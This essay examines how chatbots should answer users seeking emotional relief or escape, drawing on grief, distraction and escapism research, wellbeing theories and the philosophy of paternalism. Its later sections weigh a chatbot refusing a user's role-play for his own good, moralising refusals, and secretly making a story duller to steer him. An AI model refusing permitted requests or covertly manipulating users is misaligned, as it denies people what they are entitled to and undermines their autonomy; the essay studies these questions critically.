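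Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) reviewed 15 trials in their Cochrane systematic review, *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*. They could combine data from only some of the trials, most of which were of poor quality. They found no evidence that a single debriefing session prevented PTSD or reduced depression or anxiety. Between six and 13 months, debriefed people had slightly more severe PTSD symptoms, by 0.26 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.50). The most alarming figure, odds of PTSD about 2.5 times as high after debriefing, came from the burn trial alone. The evidence for lack of benefit is therefore much stronger than the evidence for harm. Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

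The emotional part of debriefing might temporarily harm some people. In *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 236 adults to one of three groups about two weeks after an assault or accident. One group went through the event and their emotions in detail, another learned about stress symptoms and how to cope with them, and the third had no debriefing. All three groups improved, with no significant difference overall. But among people who already had at least two symptoms of hyperarousal, such as poor sleep or being easily startled, those who had the emotional debriefing had more PTSD symptoms than those who had no debriefing at six weeks, though not at six months.

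Debriefing may work better for the groups it was designed for. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a meta-analysis of debriefing after trauma at work, includes four controlled studies that found a benefit and one that found harm. Even so, it found no consistent evidence of benefit overall.

These trials mostly concerned accidents, assaults and burns, and an hour of guided recall is much more intensive than a chatbot asking how someone is coping. Still, the trials weaken the argument that the mourner will suffer later if she doesn't talk tonight. They are no reason to discourage her from talking if she wants to, and the Oxford researchers also recommended immediate support and practical help for distressed patients.

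### Time off from grief

In the dual process model of grief, which the psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut published in 1999, turning away from a loss is part of coping with it. Bereaved people face two kinds of strain. One comes from the loss itself, and coping with it includes crying, longing and remembering. The other comes from living without the person, which can mean learning to do their share of the housework or finding a new social role. *Development and evaluation of the Good Grief program for young people*, which uses the model to help young people bereaved by cancer, lists distraction from grief among the ways of coping with this second kind.

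Stroebe and Schut think people adjust best by moving back and forth between the two, a process they call oscillation. *My Tears Have Been My Food, Both Day and Night* quotes their view that the bereaved confront aspects of the loss at times and "at other times avoid them". They do not expect bereaved people to finish grieving before starting to live again.

Some research on bereaved people is consistent with this. Bonanno and Burton describe a study of people with high levels of depressive symptoms four months after a loss. Those whose emotions changed with the situation had far fewer symptoms at 18 months, while those whose emotions did not change stayed depressed. People who showed positive emotion when it suited the situation also improved more. The study did not measure oscillation directly, and more severe depression may have flattened people's responses.

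On this account, an hour of silly questions gives a rest to a mourner who has just been to a funeral, and doesn't mean she is failing to grieve. She doesn't need the chatbot to remind her what happened. Under this model, there would be more reason for concern if she were still filling every evening with quizzes in six months and could not bear to hear the dead person's name. Someone who spent every evening with old photographs and could not manage the shopping would also be a concern.

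### Distraction as a skill

Some therapists teach distraction deliberately. The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) for people who were chronically suicidal, and distraction is one of its "crisis survival skills". A crisis here is a very stressful, short-term situation that the person feels pressure to resolve immediately. The skills are meant to get someone through it without making it worse, and aren't expected to solve the underlying problem.

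Patients learn the distraction skills with the acronym ACCEPTS:

- Activities, such as cleaning a room or going for a walk
- Contributing, or doing something for another person
- Comparisons, for example with a time when things were worse
- Emotions, which means producing a different one, perhaps with a funny film
- Pushing away, or setting the problem aside for a while
- Thoughts, such as counting or doing a puzzle
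- Sensations, such as holding ice or listening to loud music

Silly trivia would count as distraction through both emotions and thoughts. Linehan recommends the crisis skills when pain is intense and the person can't relieve it quickly, or when acting on an emotion would make matters worse. She advises against using them for everyday problems or to solve all of life's problems. Other parts of DBT teach people to solve problems and change emotions. Trials have generally tested DBT as a package, so they provide little evidence of how much the distraction contributes.

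Alcohol can leave the drinker with new problems by Monday, so it doesn't fit well with skills meant to avoid making things worse, even though he might describe his weekend as getting through a crisis too. The company he asks for is different, because a conversation or a game could distract him without the drink.

### Two kinds of escape

People may also escape for pleasure, without any crisis. The Norwegian psychologist Frode Stenseng starts from the idea that self-awareness can be tiring, because people go over past failures and worry about future ones. An absorbing activity takes their attention off themselves. Stenseng distinguishes two reasons for wanting this. In self-suppression, a person uses the activity to keep out unpleasant thoughts and feelings about themselves. In self-expansion, they use it to gain something, such as enjoyment, a new experience or a sense of skill.

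*Post-gaming return to reality* (Strojny and Strojny, 2026) summarises his findings on video games. Players who scored high on self-suppression tended to be more vulnerable to depression, less satisfied with life and lower in self-control, and they had more symptoms of disordered gaming. Self-expansion was associated with positive feelings and had no significant link to disordered gaming. *Running to get "lost"?* found a similar pattern among recreational runners, with greater wellbeing associated with self-expansion and lower wellbeing with self-suppression. Self-suppression was also more strongly associated with dependence on exercise than self-expansion was.

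As with avoidance, these correlations don't show which came first. The two motives also often occur together. In Strojny and Strojny's first survey, of 259 Polish gamers, the motives had a correlation of 0.52, and self-expansion was weakly associated with disordered gaming. In their second, of 193 students, both associations were much weaker. So a person's motive may help indicate risk, but it won't divide users neatly into two groups.

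Strojny and Strojny suggest looking at what happens after the game ends. They asked players about "post-gaming return", meaning how easily they stopped thinking about the game and took up other activities. In the first survey, self-suppression alone accounted for 18% of the variation in symptoms of disordered gaming. Adding post-gaming return raised this to 51%. In the second survey, it rose from 21% to 36%.

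Part of this probably comes from overlap between the questionnaires. A player who "immediately" wonders when they can play again scores low on return, and that preoccupation is also close to a symptom of disordered gaming. The researchers' statistical tests suggest the two measures are related but distinct. Both surveys questioned people only once, so they can't show whether an easy return protects players or whether players without a problem find it easier to stop.

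The tenant could be escaping in either sense. He may use the role-play to avoid feeling like a failure, or he may be proud of a world he has spent three months building, and the same number of letters would have piled up in both cases.

### What separates helpful relief from harmful relief

This research suggests looking at how long the relief goes on, how rigidly the person relies on it, what they neglect in the meantime, and whether they return to the matter. These criteria are a reasonable inference from separate lines of work, but they have not been validated as a test, and how well a model can detect them in a chat is a separate question.

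Duration is the easiest to measure and probably the least informative by itself. Many people read novels every night for decades and are fine. Duration matters more when a problem needs attention, because delay can make it worse. The laboratory evidence for distraction covers short periods, and DBT teaches it for short crises, so neither offers much support for using it to put off the same problem for months. Grief has no obvious deadline, so a chatbot would have little basis for deciding that a mourner had spent too many evenings distracting herself from it.

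A person relies on relief rigidly when they use the same response whatever the situation and whether or not it works. The checker's questions take seconds and have lasted only one evening, so they would hardly count if judged by duration, but asking the same question for the twentieth time suggests a problem. Strojny and Strojny note that earlier writers on escapism considered it maladaptive only when people used it habitually and inflexibly. By that standard, habit alone does not make escapism maladaptive. Someone who plays the same game every night but skips it when a friend calls is not being rigid.

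Neglect probably deserves the most weight, because it connects the relief to a specific harm. How much it matters depends on whether the problem will get worse if left alone and whether the person can do anything about it. Both are probably true of the tenant's letters, while most of what the mourner has put off can wait until next week. For the drinker, the answer depends on facts he may not have mentioned, such as whether he has eaten or whether anyone is relying on him this weekend.

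On the first night, nobody can know whether a person will return to the problem or loss. A chatbot can still make returning easier, for instance by talking about the funeral tomorrow as readily as it asked trivia questions tonight. Returning means acting on the problem or letting oneself feel the loss for a while, not just ruminating. If the tenant opened his post every Saturday and dealt with what he found, his ninety nights of role-play would be little cause for concern.

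## Which of a person's wishes show what is good for them?

The main philosophical theories of wellbeing mostly agree that the tenant should open his letters soon, though for different reasons. They disagree more about the drinker, and most about a person who understands everything they will lose by escaping and still prefers to escape. Research on emotion complicates the question further by showing that people sometimes want to feel worse.

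Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is good for a person in itself, unlike things such as money, which are good only for what they bring. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) sorts theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that we can assess wellbeing at a particular time or over a whole life. For example, a drunken evening could be the best part of someone's week and still make their year worse.

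### Pleasure and pain

Hedonists think a person's wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, one of the founders of utilitarianism, measured an experience mainly by its intensity and duration, so in principle the tenant could add up the pleasure of his evenings. Suppose the story gives him two units of pleasure a night, or 180 over ninety nights. If he then loses his flat because of the delay and spends four months at three units of misery a day, that adds up to about 360 units of misery, which outweighs the pleasure. The numbers are invented, but a hedonist could object to the role-play on these grounds while caring only about how the tenant feels.

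On the same scale, feeling nothing counts as zero. If the drinker would otherwise have had a miserable weekend, zero is an improvement, and a hedonist would not object to the numbness itself. But he may be ill and ashamed on Monday, and if he drinks like this every weekend, he will also feel nothing on days that would have been good. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that indulging addictive pleasures may leave people with less reward over time. Hedonism can therefore provide reasons against habitual numbing, even though it looks like the theory most favourable to requests for relief.

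Critics of Bentham use a thought experiment that also applies to numbing. A soul must choose between eighty years as a human being and life as a barely conscious oyster with faint pleasures. If only the amount of pleasure matters, a long enough oyster life must be better, which many people refuse to accept. John Stuart Mill answered this kind of objection by arguing that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. A follower of Mill could rate the tenant's three months of inventing a world above three equally pleasant months of scrolling.

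### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument against hedonism in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. It would never break down, and you wouldn't know you were in it. If hedonism is right and only felt experience matters, you should plug in. Nozick thought this would be a serious mistake, because people want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they do and are.

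The checker faces a small version of this problem. If a chatbot tells her the stove is off, she feels calm for a few minutes, whether or not it is. A hedonist counts that calm as good for her until the fear returns or the stove starts a fire. But she asked because she wanted the stove to be off, and the chatbot's guess doesn't affect whether it is.

The tenant's role-play differs from Nozick's experience machine because he knows the story is fiction, he can stop, and he really is helping to write it. Nozick's argument applies to him mainly if the feeling of running an imaginary kingdom has replaced any attempt to run his own affairs.

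In 2010 Felipe De Brigard suggested that people refuse to plug into the experience machine partly because they don't want to leave the life they know. To test this, he asked participants to imagine that they were already in a machine and to choose whether to leave. When he told them that their real life was in a prison, 87% chose to stay. About half stayed when he told them nothing about their real life, or said that they were rich artists. If people cared about reality above everything else, we would expect far more of them to leave.

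In a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, more than four in five participants rejected Nozick's machine, but some gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a fear that it would malfunction. So he asked others about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half more. Neither option was more familiar to the stranger. When asked what was best for the stranger himself, just over half of the participants chose the machine.

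These results weaken the claim that nearly everyone sees immediately that the machine is bad for them. They don't remove the objection to hedonism, because almost half of Weijers's participants still thought reality was better for a man who would enjoy it less. Surveys also can't settle what is good for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it unsound to dismiss hedonism because of the machine alone. It suggests a hedonist might reply that people get more pleasure from activities they believe are worth doing for other reasons, so the belief behind their dislike of the machine may itself make them happier.

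### Getting what one wants

Desire theorists say that a person is better off the more they get what they want. They must actually get it, so someone who wants to write a novel gains nothing from only seeming to have written one. In the simplest version, only present desires count. The drinker wants to feel nothing, so on this view drinking is good for him tonight. Few philosophers find this version satisfactory, since a theory of wellbeing should cover a whole life.

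Most desire theorists therefore look at a person's desires over time, which changes their verdict on the tenant. He wants the next chapter, but presumably he also wants to keep his home. Both of these conflicting desires are his own, so nobody has to tell him what he ought to want. His desire for a home will probably last longer, and many of his other desires depend on it.

Measuring a person's good by adding up their fulfilled desires creates a different problem, which Derek Parfit showed with an imaginary drug. The drug is free and gives no pleasure, but anyone who takes it wakes every morning with a strong desire for more and suffers badly without it. Taking the drug would let a person fulfil a strong desire every day, yet there seems to be no reason to start. Some commercial chatbots fit this example. A company could fulfil more desires by making the tenant crave a chapter each night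 and then supplying it. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole avoids this problem, since most people would rather not have the craving.

People also form desires about their whole lives without knowing much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who grows up in a monastery and has the chance to become a cook or gardener outside it. He has no idea what either life is like, so he stays. His choice is weak evidence that staying is best for him. Some desire theorists therefore count only what a person would want if they were fully informed.

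In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton judges what is good for a person by what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want. He describes Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk because it is familiar. But Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, which would also help with the homesickness. The informed Lonnie serves as an adviser, so what matters is what he would recommend to someone in Lonnie's condition, not what he would like to drink himself.

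The tenant's preference for the story over the letters is almost by definition uninformed, because he hasn't read the letters. He would be better placed if he knew what was in them, whether it was an eviction warning or only notice of a boiler inspection. The adviser would therefore tell him to open them, and might well tell him to enjoy a chapter of the story afterwards.

Information may not change the drinker's mind. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her, while others think any theory that implies this must be wrong. Philosophers would disagree in the same way about a person who chose years of numbness knowing exactly what she would lose.

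### Goods that don't depend on wanting them

According to objective list theories, some things are good for people for reasons other than that they enjoy or want them. Friendship and knowledge are common examples. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) mentions health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. By such a list, the tenant is risking his shelter, and also his autonomy if he can no longer choose to deal with his post. The drinker is risking his health and perhaps his relationships.

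But a list of goods doesn't imply that every evening must contain all of them. The drinker could feel nothing on Saturday night and still have his health, his friends and his work in the spring. Many lists also include pleasure or freedom from pain, so a break from misery can itself be good for him. An objective list theorist can therefore think that numbness is a poor way to live and still see little wrong with one night of it.

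Critics often call these theories elitist because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory, in which the goods on the list benefit a person only if they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. On that view, a dinner with friends does the drinker no good if he sits through it wishing he were at home. A theory of wellbeing does not settle the separate moral question of whether an AI may act on a judgement about someone's good. A person could hold a demanding view of the good life and still oppose all interference with how others live.

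### Wanting to want something else

Anderson and colleagues describe a person who enjoys smoking but feels disdain for the habit. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory around such conflicts in his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People desire things, such as a cigarette, but they also have desires about their own desires. Frankfurt focused on cases where a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He contrasted an unwilling addict, who takes a drug but wishes his desire for it did not move him to act, with a willing addict, who is glad that it does.

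The drinker could be either of them. If he wants to be numb but wishes he didn't, a chatbot that encourages him to open another bottle is supporting a desire he wants to overcome. His stated emotional goal is sincere, but it leaves out his wish not to have it. Users sometimes reveal such a wish unprompted, for instance by writing "I hate that I do this every weekend".

A person's higher-order wish may not be what they really want. In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still just a desire, and asked why it should be any more the person's own than other desires. A third desire, in favour of the second, would raise the same question. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly, with no remaining conflict. But people can be wholehearted about wishes they absorbed from others without much thought.

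Suppose the mourner wants to cry but wishes she didn't want to, because her family taught her that crying is weak. That wish is higher-order, so a chatbot that always sided with higher-order wishes would help her suppress her grief. Frankfurt's distinction is still useful, because such a conflict is a good reason to ask the user about it. But the chatbot needs some other reason to decide which side of the conflict is better for her.

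### Adaptive preferences

People may also want less than they could reasonably expect because they have got used to having little. Philosophers call these wishes adaptive preferences. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others. An AI that gave them only what they asked for would help to keep them deprived.

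After three months the tenant might write that he never much liked having visitors. That may be true, or he may have stopped wanting them because he couldn't face anyone seeing the pile of envelopes. Theories based on actual desires have trouble with the second possibility, since a person who wants less is easier to satisfy. Asking what he would want if he were informed helps only partly, because he could know all the facts about his situation and still have no hope of improving it. Objective list theorists can say that friendship is good for him whether or not he wants it.

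Adapting isn't always a loss, though. Someone who goes deaf and takes up painting has adjusted well, and the mourner will have to stop expecting a phone call from the person who died. A rough test is whether the person would still prefer what they have if the alternative were easily available. A chatbot could ask the tenant whether he would like company if the letters were dealt with. It shouldn't assume that every modest wish is a symptom, because plenty of people are content with quiet evenings.

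### What people want to feel

A stated emotional goal is usually a wish to feel better. Tuck, Taillon and Thompson (2026), in *Prohedonic Emotion Regulation Goals in Everyday Life*, surveyed 179 adults up to five times a day for two weeks about the event that had most changed their feelings. On average, participants said in 82% of their surveys that they had wanted to reduce negative emotions, increase or keep positive ones, or both. People with more symptoms of depression were no less likely to want this.

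But people also seek unpleasant feelings when they expect them to be useful. In *What do people want to feel and why?*, the psychologist Maya Tamir argues that people may prefer a useful emotion to a pleasant one when the later benefits outweigh the immediate ones. In *Business or Pleasure?* (2007), participants who saw worry and fear as useful for avoiding threats preferred activities likely to make them more worried before a threatening task. An implicit measure of how useful they found these emotions predicted their choices, but their explicit opinions did not, so people may not always be able to explain why they want to feel bad.

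A negotiation experiment by Tamir, Ford and Gilliam, reported in *Evidence for utilitarian motives in emotion regulation*, distinguished wanting anger because it is useful from liking anger in general. Participants who meant to confront another person thought anger would be more useful than those who meant to collaborate did. However, among those who meant to confront, only the ones who expected to earn money for performing well were motivated to make themselves angrier.

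Wanting an unpleasant feeling when it is useful may even be a sign of wellbeing. In *Should people pursue feelings that feel good or feelings that do good?* (2012), people who wanted more anger when it was useful, and less when it wasn't, had greater wellbeing. *Knowing when to seek anger* (2015) similarly found that psychologically healthier people wanted less anger overall but more in confrontations. These are associations, so they don't show that seeking anger makes anyone healthier. But they suggest that a chatbot shouldn't calm the tenant down by default if he asks it to get him angry enough to phone his landlord.

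People with depression sometimes choose sadness, and the reason is less clear. *Sad as a Matter of Choice?* (Millgram, Joormann and colleagues, 2015) compared depressed and non-depressed students in three experiments with 61 to 65 participants each. In one, students chose whether to look again at images they had just seen. Depressed students chose about 5.4 of the ten sad images and the other students about 3.6, while both groups chose nearly all the happy ones. In another, 62% of the depressed students picked a sad piece of music to hear in full, compared with 24% of the other students. In the last, the researchers taught students to change their reactions to an image by thinking about it differently. Depressed students chose to strengthen their reactions to sad images 58% of the time, compared with 33% for the other students.

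Millgram and colleagues concluded that depressed people may steer their emotions towards sadness, rather than simply lacking the skill to escape it. The researchers suggest that sadness may feel familiar to depressed people, or that depressed people may believe they deserve it. If a person does think they deserve to be sad, the wish for sadness looks much like an adaptive preference. But when asked directly, both depressed and non-depressed students said they wanted happiness far more than sadness. On a scale from one to seven, the depressed students rated their desire for happiness at 6.4 on average and their desire for sadness at 2.1.

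Yoon, Verona and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Depressed People Prefer Sad Music?*, repeated the music experiment with 76 female students and got a similar result. They also asked the students for their reasons. Of the 21 depressed students who chose sad music, 13 said it was relaxing, calming or soothing, and only three gave reasons to do with negative emotion. The depressed group also reported less sadness and more happiness with their chosen music than at the start of the session. This comparison is rough, because the first rating was of their current mood and the second was of how the music made them feel. Calm also doesn't fully explain the preference, because in a second task depressed students were more drawn than others to low-energy sad music but not to low-energy happy music.

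The students in both studies were young, so *Sad as a Matter of Evidence* (Arens and Stangier, 2020) tested 50 depressed outpatients with an average age of 41. About half of them chose sad music, compared with about a third of a control group. The depressed patients who chose it more often said that it made them feel like themselves than that it made them feel good. The reverse was true of control participants who chose it.

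A user who asks for something sad might therefore want to calm down, to feel like themselves, or to feel sadder, and the request would look the same in each case. There is some reason to worry about depressed people who do not much want to be happy. Millgram (2019), in *Motivations for Happiness or Sadness in Depression*, followed 102 students into a stressful exam period. Among those with depression, the less they had wanted to feel happy, the more symptoms they had months later, even after the researchers controlled for earlier symptoms.

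People can also distract themselves from good feelings. PsyPost's *Depressed individuals tend to avoid experiencing positive emotions, study finds* (2024) describes research in which depressed students were more likely than others to distract themselves from pleasant feelings in daily life. So when a user gets good news and wants to change the subject, the chatbot can't assume they are trying to get away from pain.

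This research undermines the assumption that being willing to feel worse is wiser than wanting to feel better. A person may seek anger to get a fair deal, or sadness because they think they deserve nothing else. Whether the wish is wise depends on what the feeling is for. A hedonist can agree, since feeling bad for a while may make someone happier in the long run.

### What an AI could follow

AI developers also have to decide which signs of a user's wishes a system should act on. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that developers have relied heavily on preferences, including what people's clicks suggest they want, although preferences can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Gabriel's 2020 paper distinguishes six things an AI could be designed to follow, which can be roughly matched to the theories of wellbeing.

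| The AI follows | What it might do with the tenant | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell exactly the chapter he orders | None, though an order is some evidence of a desire |
| Expressed intentions | Work out that he means to relax, and adjust the chapter to suit | Satisfaction of present desires |
| Revealed preferences | Have the story ready, since he has chosen it ninety times | Satisfaction of actual desires, as shown by choices |
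| Informed preferences | Consider what he would want if he knew what the letters contained | Satisfaction of informed desires |
| Interests | Weigh the story against his home, health and relationships | Objective lists, or hedonism over a whole life |
| Values | Also consider other people, such as a flatmate on the same lease | No theory of wellbeing alone |

Gabriel finds problems with every option. An AI that follows instructions too literally repeats the mistake in the story of King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted exactly. Intentions can rest on false beliefs. Revealed preferences are hard to read because many different sets of aims could explain the same behaviour. The tenant's ninety nights could mean that he loved the story, dreaded the letters, or had no idea the letters mattered.

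Informed preferences avoid some of these errors, but Gabriel points out that a fully informed and instrumentally rational person could still have harmful aims. He prefers interests, since people disagree less about the basic elements of wellbeing than about what it is rational to want. Developers take a similar approach when they tell a model to consider users' long-term wellbeing, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. But what serves one user may harm others, so Gabriel favours principles that let users direct the AI to some extent but limit what it may do.

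Frankfurt's higher-order wishes have no row of their own, but when a user states them in advance they come closest to expressed intentions. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) favours AI that helps people live up to their own "higher-order goals", when they have agreed to such help, over a system that defines those goals for them. Anderson and colleagues compatibly propose an optional mode that developers would train for long-term wellbeing and that the user could still overrule. Under either arrangement, the drinker could ask on Monday for help with drinking less and tell the chatbot on Saturday to forget it. Watson's objection applies here too, because Monday's wish is not more truly his just because it came first or sounds more sensible.

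### How far the theories agree

The theories have similar implications in most ordinary cases. Trivia on the night after a funeral is pleasant, the mourner wants it, she would probably still want it if she knew more, and it takes away nothing on any theory's list of what is good for a person. For the tenant, all the theories that include effects after tonight favour opening the letters, and none of them requires him to give up the story.

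Practical help might serve several of the tenant's wishes at once. In *Helping to Feel Better or Do Better?*, Pauw, Kirin and Righetti (2026) studied how romantic partners support each other when one wants to feel better or make progress with a goal. They concluded that help solving the problem may be especially effective for both. Their findings may not apply to chatbots, and they warn that unsolicited advice can backfire. Still, if the tenant accepted an offer to go through one letter with him, he might end the evening less afraid and better informed.

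This agreement depends on facts about the person. Hedonists want the letters opened because eviction would make the tenant miserable, and desire theorists because he wants to keep his home. If he wouldn't mind losing it, their reasons mostly disappear, but someone who puts shelter on an objective list still has a reason to want the letters opened. The drinker's case depends on such facts even more. On any of the theories, a single numb weekend may be harmless or even a relief. After a year of them, a hedonist would ask how much pleasure he had missed, a desire theorist whether this was the life he wanted, and an objective list theorist whether his health and friendships had suffered.

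The theories disagree when the answers to those questions conflict. Imagine the tenant reads every letter, gives up the flat without regret, and moves to a cheap room where he plays every evening and sees nobody. He is happy there, he knows what he has given up, and he doesn't wish he wanted anything else. A hedonist and an informed-desire theorist could both say his life is going well, unless another life would make him happier. Many objective list theorists would say it lacks something important, whatever he thinks of it. A designer deciding how a chatbot should respond to this man has to choose between these views or leave the judgement to him. The tenant with ninety nights of unopened post is different because he can't yet say whether he would accept what he would lose.

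## Is it paternalistic for an AI to decline?

An open refusal hardly counts as paternalism on the traditional definition, because it does little to restrict the user's freedom. It can count on newer definitions if the AI refuses because it distrusts the user's judgement. Such a refusal isn't necessarily wrong, but it needs a justification, and an AI can't use some of the justifications that a friend could.

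Suppose a chatbot tells the tenant that it won't play tonight's chapter because he needs to deal with his letters. He could object like this:

1. An adult may decide for himself in matters that concern only him.
2. By declining for his own good, the chatbot overrides his decision about such a matter.
3. Overriding an adult's decision about such a matter is wrong.
4. So the chatbot wrongs him by declining.

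The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the chatbot may decline has to reject or weaken one of them.

### Matters that concern only oneself

The first premise comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1859 that others may restrict an adult's liberty only to prevent harm to someone else. Few choices affect only the person who makes them. The tenant may share his lease with a flatmate, and the drinker may have children at home. But a chatbot often doesn't know about such people, so we will assume for now that both men risk harming only themselves.

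Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), identified two kinds of argument in Mill. The utilitarian one is that adults usually know their own interests better than outsiders do, so interference tends to backfire. This supports only a presumption against interference, because outsiders sometimes do know better. The tenant can't easily judge what the letters mean for him, since he hasn't read them. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, defends a narrower version, in which a person's own judgement is decisive in particular situations. This would naturally cover the tenant's judgement of whether the story relaxes him, but not his judgement of what his landlord intends.

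Mill also argued that choosing has value in itself. He wrote that a man's way of living is best for him because "it is his own mode". But Mill thought people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would lose the freedom he wanted to protect. Dworkin draws a more general justification from this in *Paternalism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is that restricting someone's autonomy now can sometimes preserve more of it later. A night of role-play is far less serious than slavery, but an eviction would leave the tenant with fewer choices.

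The premise therefore holds as a strong presumption. Begon observes in *Recent Work on: Paternalism* that even anti-paternalist philosophers argue only that paternalism is presumptively wrong. The tenant should say that overriding his decision is wrong unless there is a good enough reason.

### Whether a refusal overrides anything

Dworkin's encyclopedia entry sets three conditions for paternalism: an act or omission must interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy, happen without that person's consent, and be motivated only by a belief that it will promote their good.

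An open refusal doesn't clearly meet the condition about liberty, because the tenant can still write the chapter himself, read a novel or try another chatbot. Dworkin discusses a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty. The tenant likewise has no obvious claim on a chatbot's storytelling. His complaint would be stronger if he had paid for a role-play service, or if three months of his story were stored in one app and he couldn't move it.

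Other philosophers define paternalism without reference to liberty. Cholbi (2016) distinguishes the view that paternalism interferes with people's freedom to act from the view that it interferes with their rational will. He associates the second view with Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong. For Shiffrin, a paternalist substitutes her own judgement for another person's, on a matter that is properly theirs, because she thinks hers is better. A paternalist can do this by omission. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, quotes Quong's view that the core of paternalism is a negative judgement about someone's ability to advance their own interests.

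On these accounts, a refusal can be paternalistic even if the tenant could use ten other apps. Tsai's *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* gives everyday examples, such as a friend who won't drive someone to the shop for cigarettes, and a sibling who ignores a request to stop at the liquor store for fear of encouraging dependence. Neither uses force, but the other person might understandably be annoyed.

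The same refusal would not be paternalistic if it were made for a different reason. A chatbot that won't tell the checker her stove is off, because it can't see the stove, is being honest and need not doubt her competence. A company that blocks role-play for fear of a lawsuit is protecting itself. If it then says the block is for users' wellbeing, it insults them by implying a distrust that played no part in the decision.

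It's unclear whether a chatbot holds judgements about people in the sense Quong's account requires. One could attribute the judgement to the developers who set the policy, but they know nothing about the tenant. Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* argues that paternalism is objectionable because it expresses that the other person can't judge well for themselves, and that it is wrong in the way an insult is wrong. This account avoids the problem because a reply can be insulting regardless of what produced it.

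If Cornell is right, wording matters a great deal. Both "You need to face reality" and "Shall we open one letter first?" might delay the chapter, but only the first is condescending to the tenant. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed how chatbots refuse requests classed as unsafe and found that they tend to apologise and then moralise.

Cornell also points out that a less coercive act can be more objectionable. For example, secretly making the tenant's story duller restricts him less than openly refusing, but may wrong him more. The encyclopedia entry suggests that hidden influence limits a person's autonomy when it works only because they are unaware of it and would reject it if they knew. The tenant would presumably be furious if he learned that his story had been made dull on purpose.

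### Whether distrust is wrong

Quong thinks paternalism is presumptively wrong because it denies people's moral status as free and equal. Turner disagrees. He finds it hard to see how acting on a well-supported belief could be wrong merely because the belief is unflattering. Saying that someone has made a mistake also doesn't imply that they lack the ability to choose. Equal moral status doesn't depend on equal skill at making decisions, so noticing that someone is deciding badly doesn't lower it.

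Turner accepts that paternalism can damage social status, because others may think less of a person they see being treated as bad at making choices. In a private chat, usually nobody else sees this. But Tsai argues that competent adults have reason to resent being treated as incompetent, and that reason seems to apply even in private.

Turner's defence works only where the belief is justified. After ninety nights and the tenant's own account of the letters, a chatbot has good evidence that he is avoiding them, but it has no comparable evidence that the mourner is making a mistake. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, adds that Quong's account would place impossible demands on people, given a duty to reduce wrongdoing. People often make small negative judgements about how others are managing, and most of these are harmless.

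### Drink, distress and compulsion

One common reason for overriding a decision is that it wasn't really the person's own. The philosopher Joel Feinberg based soft paternalism on this idea. A soft paternalist protects people from harms they don't choose voluntarily, but leaves voluntary choices alone, however unwise. A hard paternalist will sometimes override voluntary choices too.

Mill's example was a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he does know and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him, though a hard paternalist might still stop him.

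Begon lists Feinberg's reasons for doubting that a choice is voluntary: coercion, ignorance of the facts, a disturbed emotional state, mistaken reasoning and lack of careful thought. Tsai adds intoxication and quotes Feinberg's suggestion that powerful passions and gripping moods, such as rage or depression, also belong on the list. At least one of these could apply to each of the four users.

The tenant knows that he is ignorant of what the letters contain and prefers to stay that way. A soft paternalist could tell him that a landlord's letters may include deadlines. If he still wants the story, his choice is about as informed as he will allow it to be.

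The drinker's requests are less voluntary than they would be if he were sober. But if he planned the weekend on Thursday, while sober, he is partly carrying out that plan when he makes them. It also matters what he asks for, because another round of a word game is harmless even if he is drunk, but directions for driving to the shop could be dangerous.

If the checker feels unable to stop asking, she may be the clearest case. Feinberg said that some choices can be as "alien" to us as someone else's. The checker might agree, even while typing the question again, that she would rather not be asking it.

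A mourner who asks for trivia is in the grip of a strong mood and probably hasn't thought carefully about her request. Read literally, Feinberg's list makes the request less than fully voluntary, but that would be an absurd reason to refuse it.

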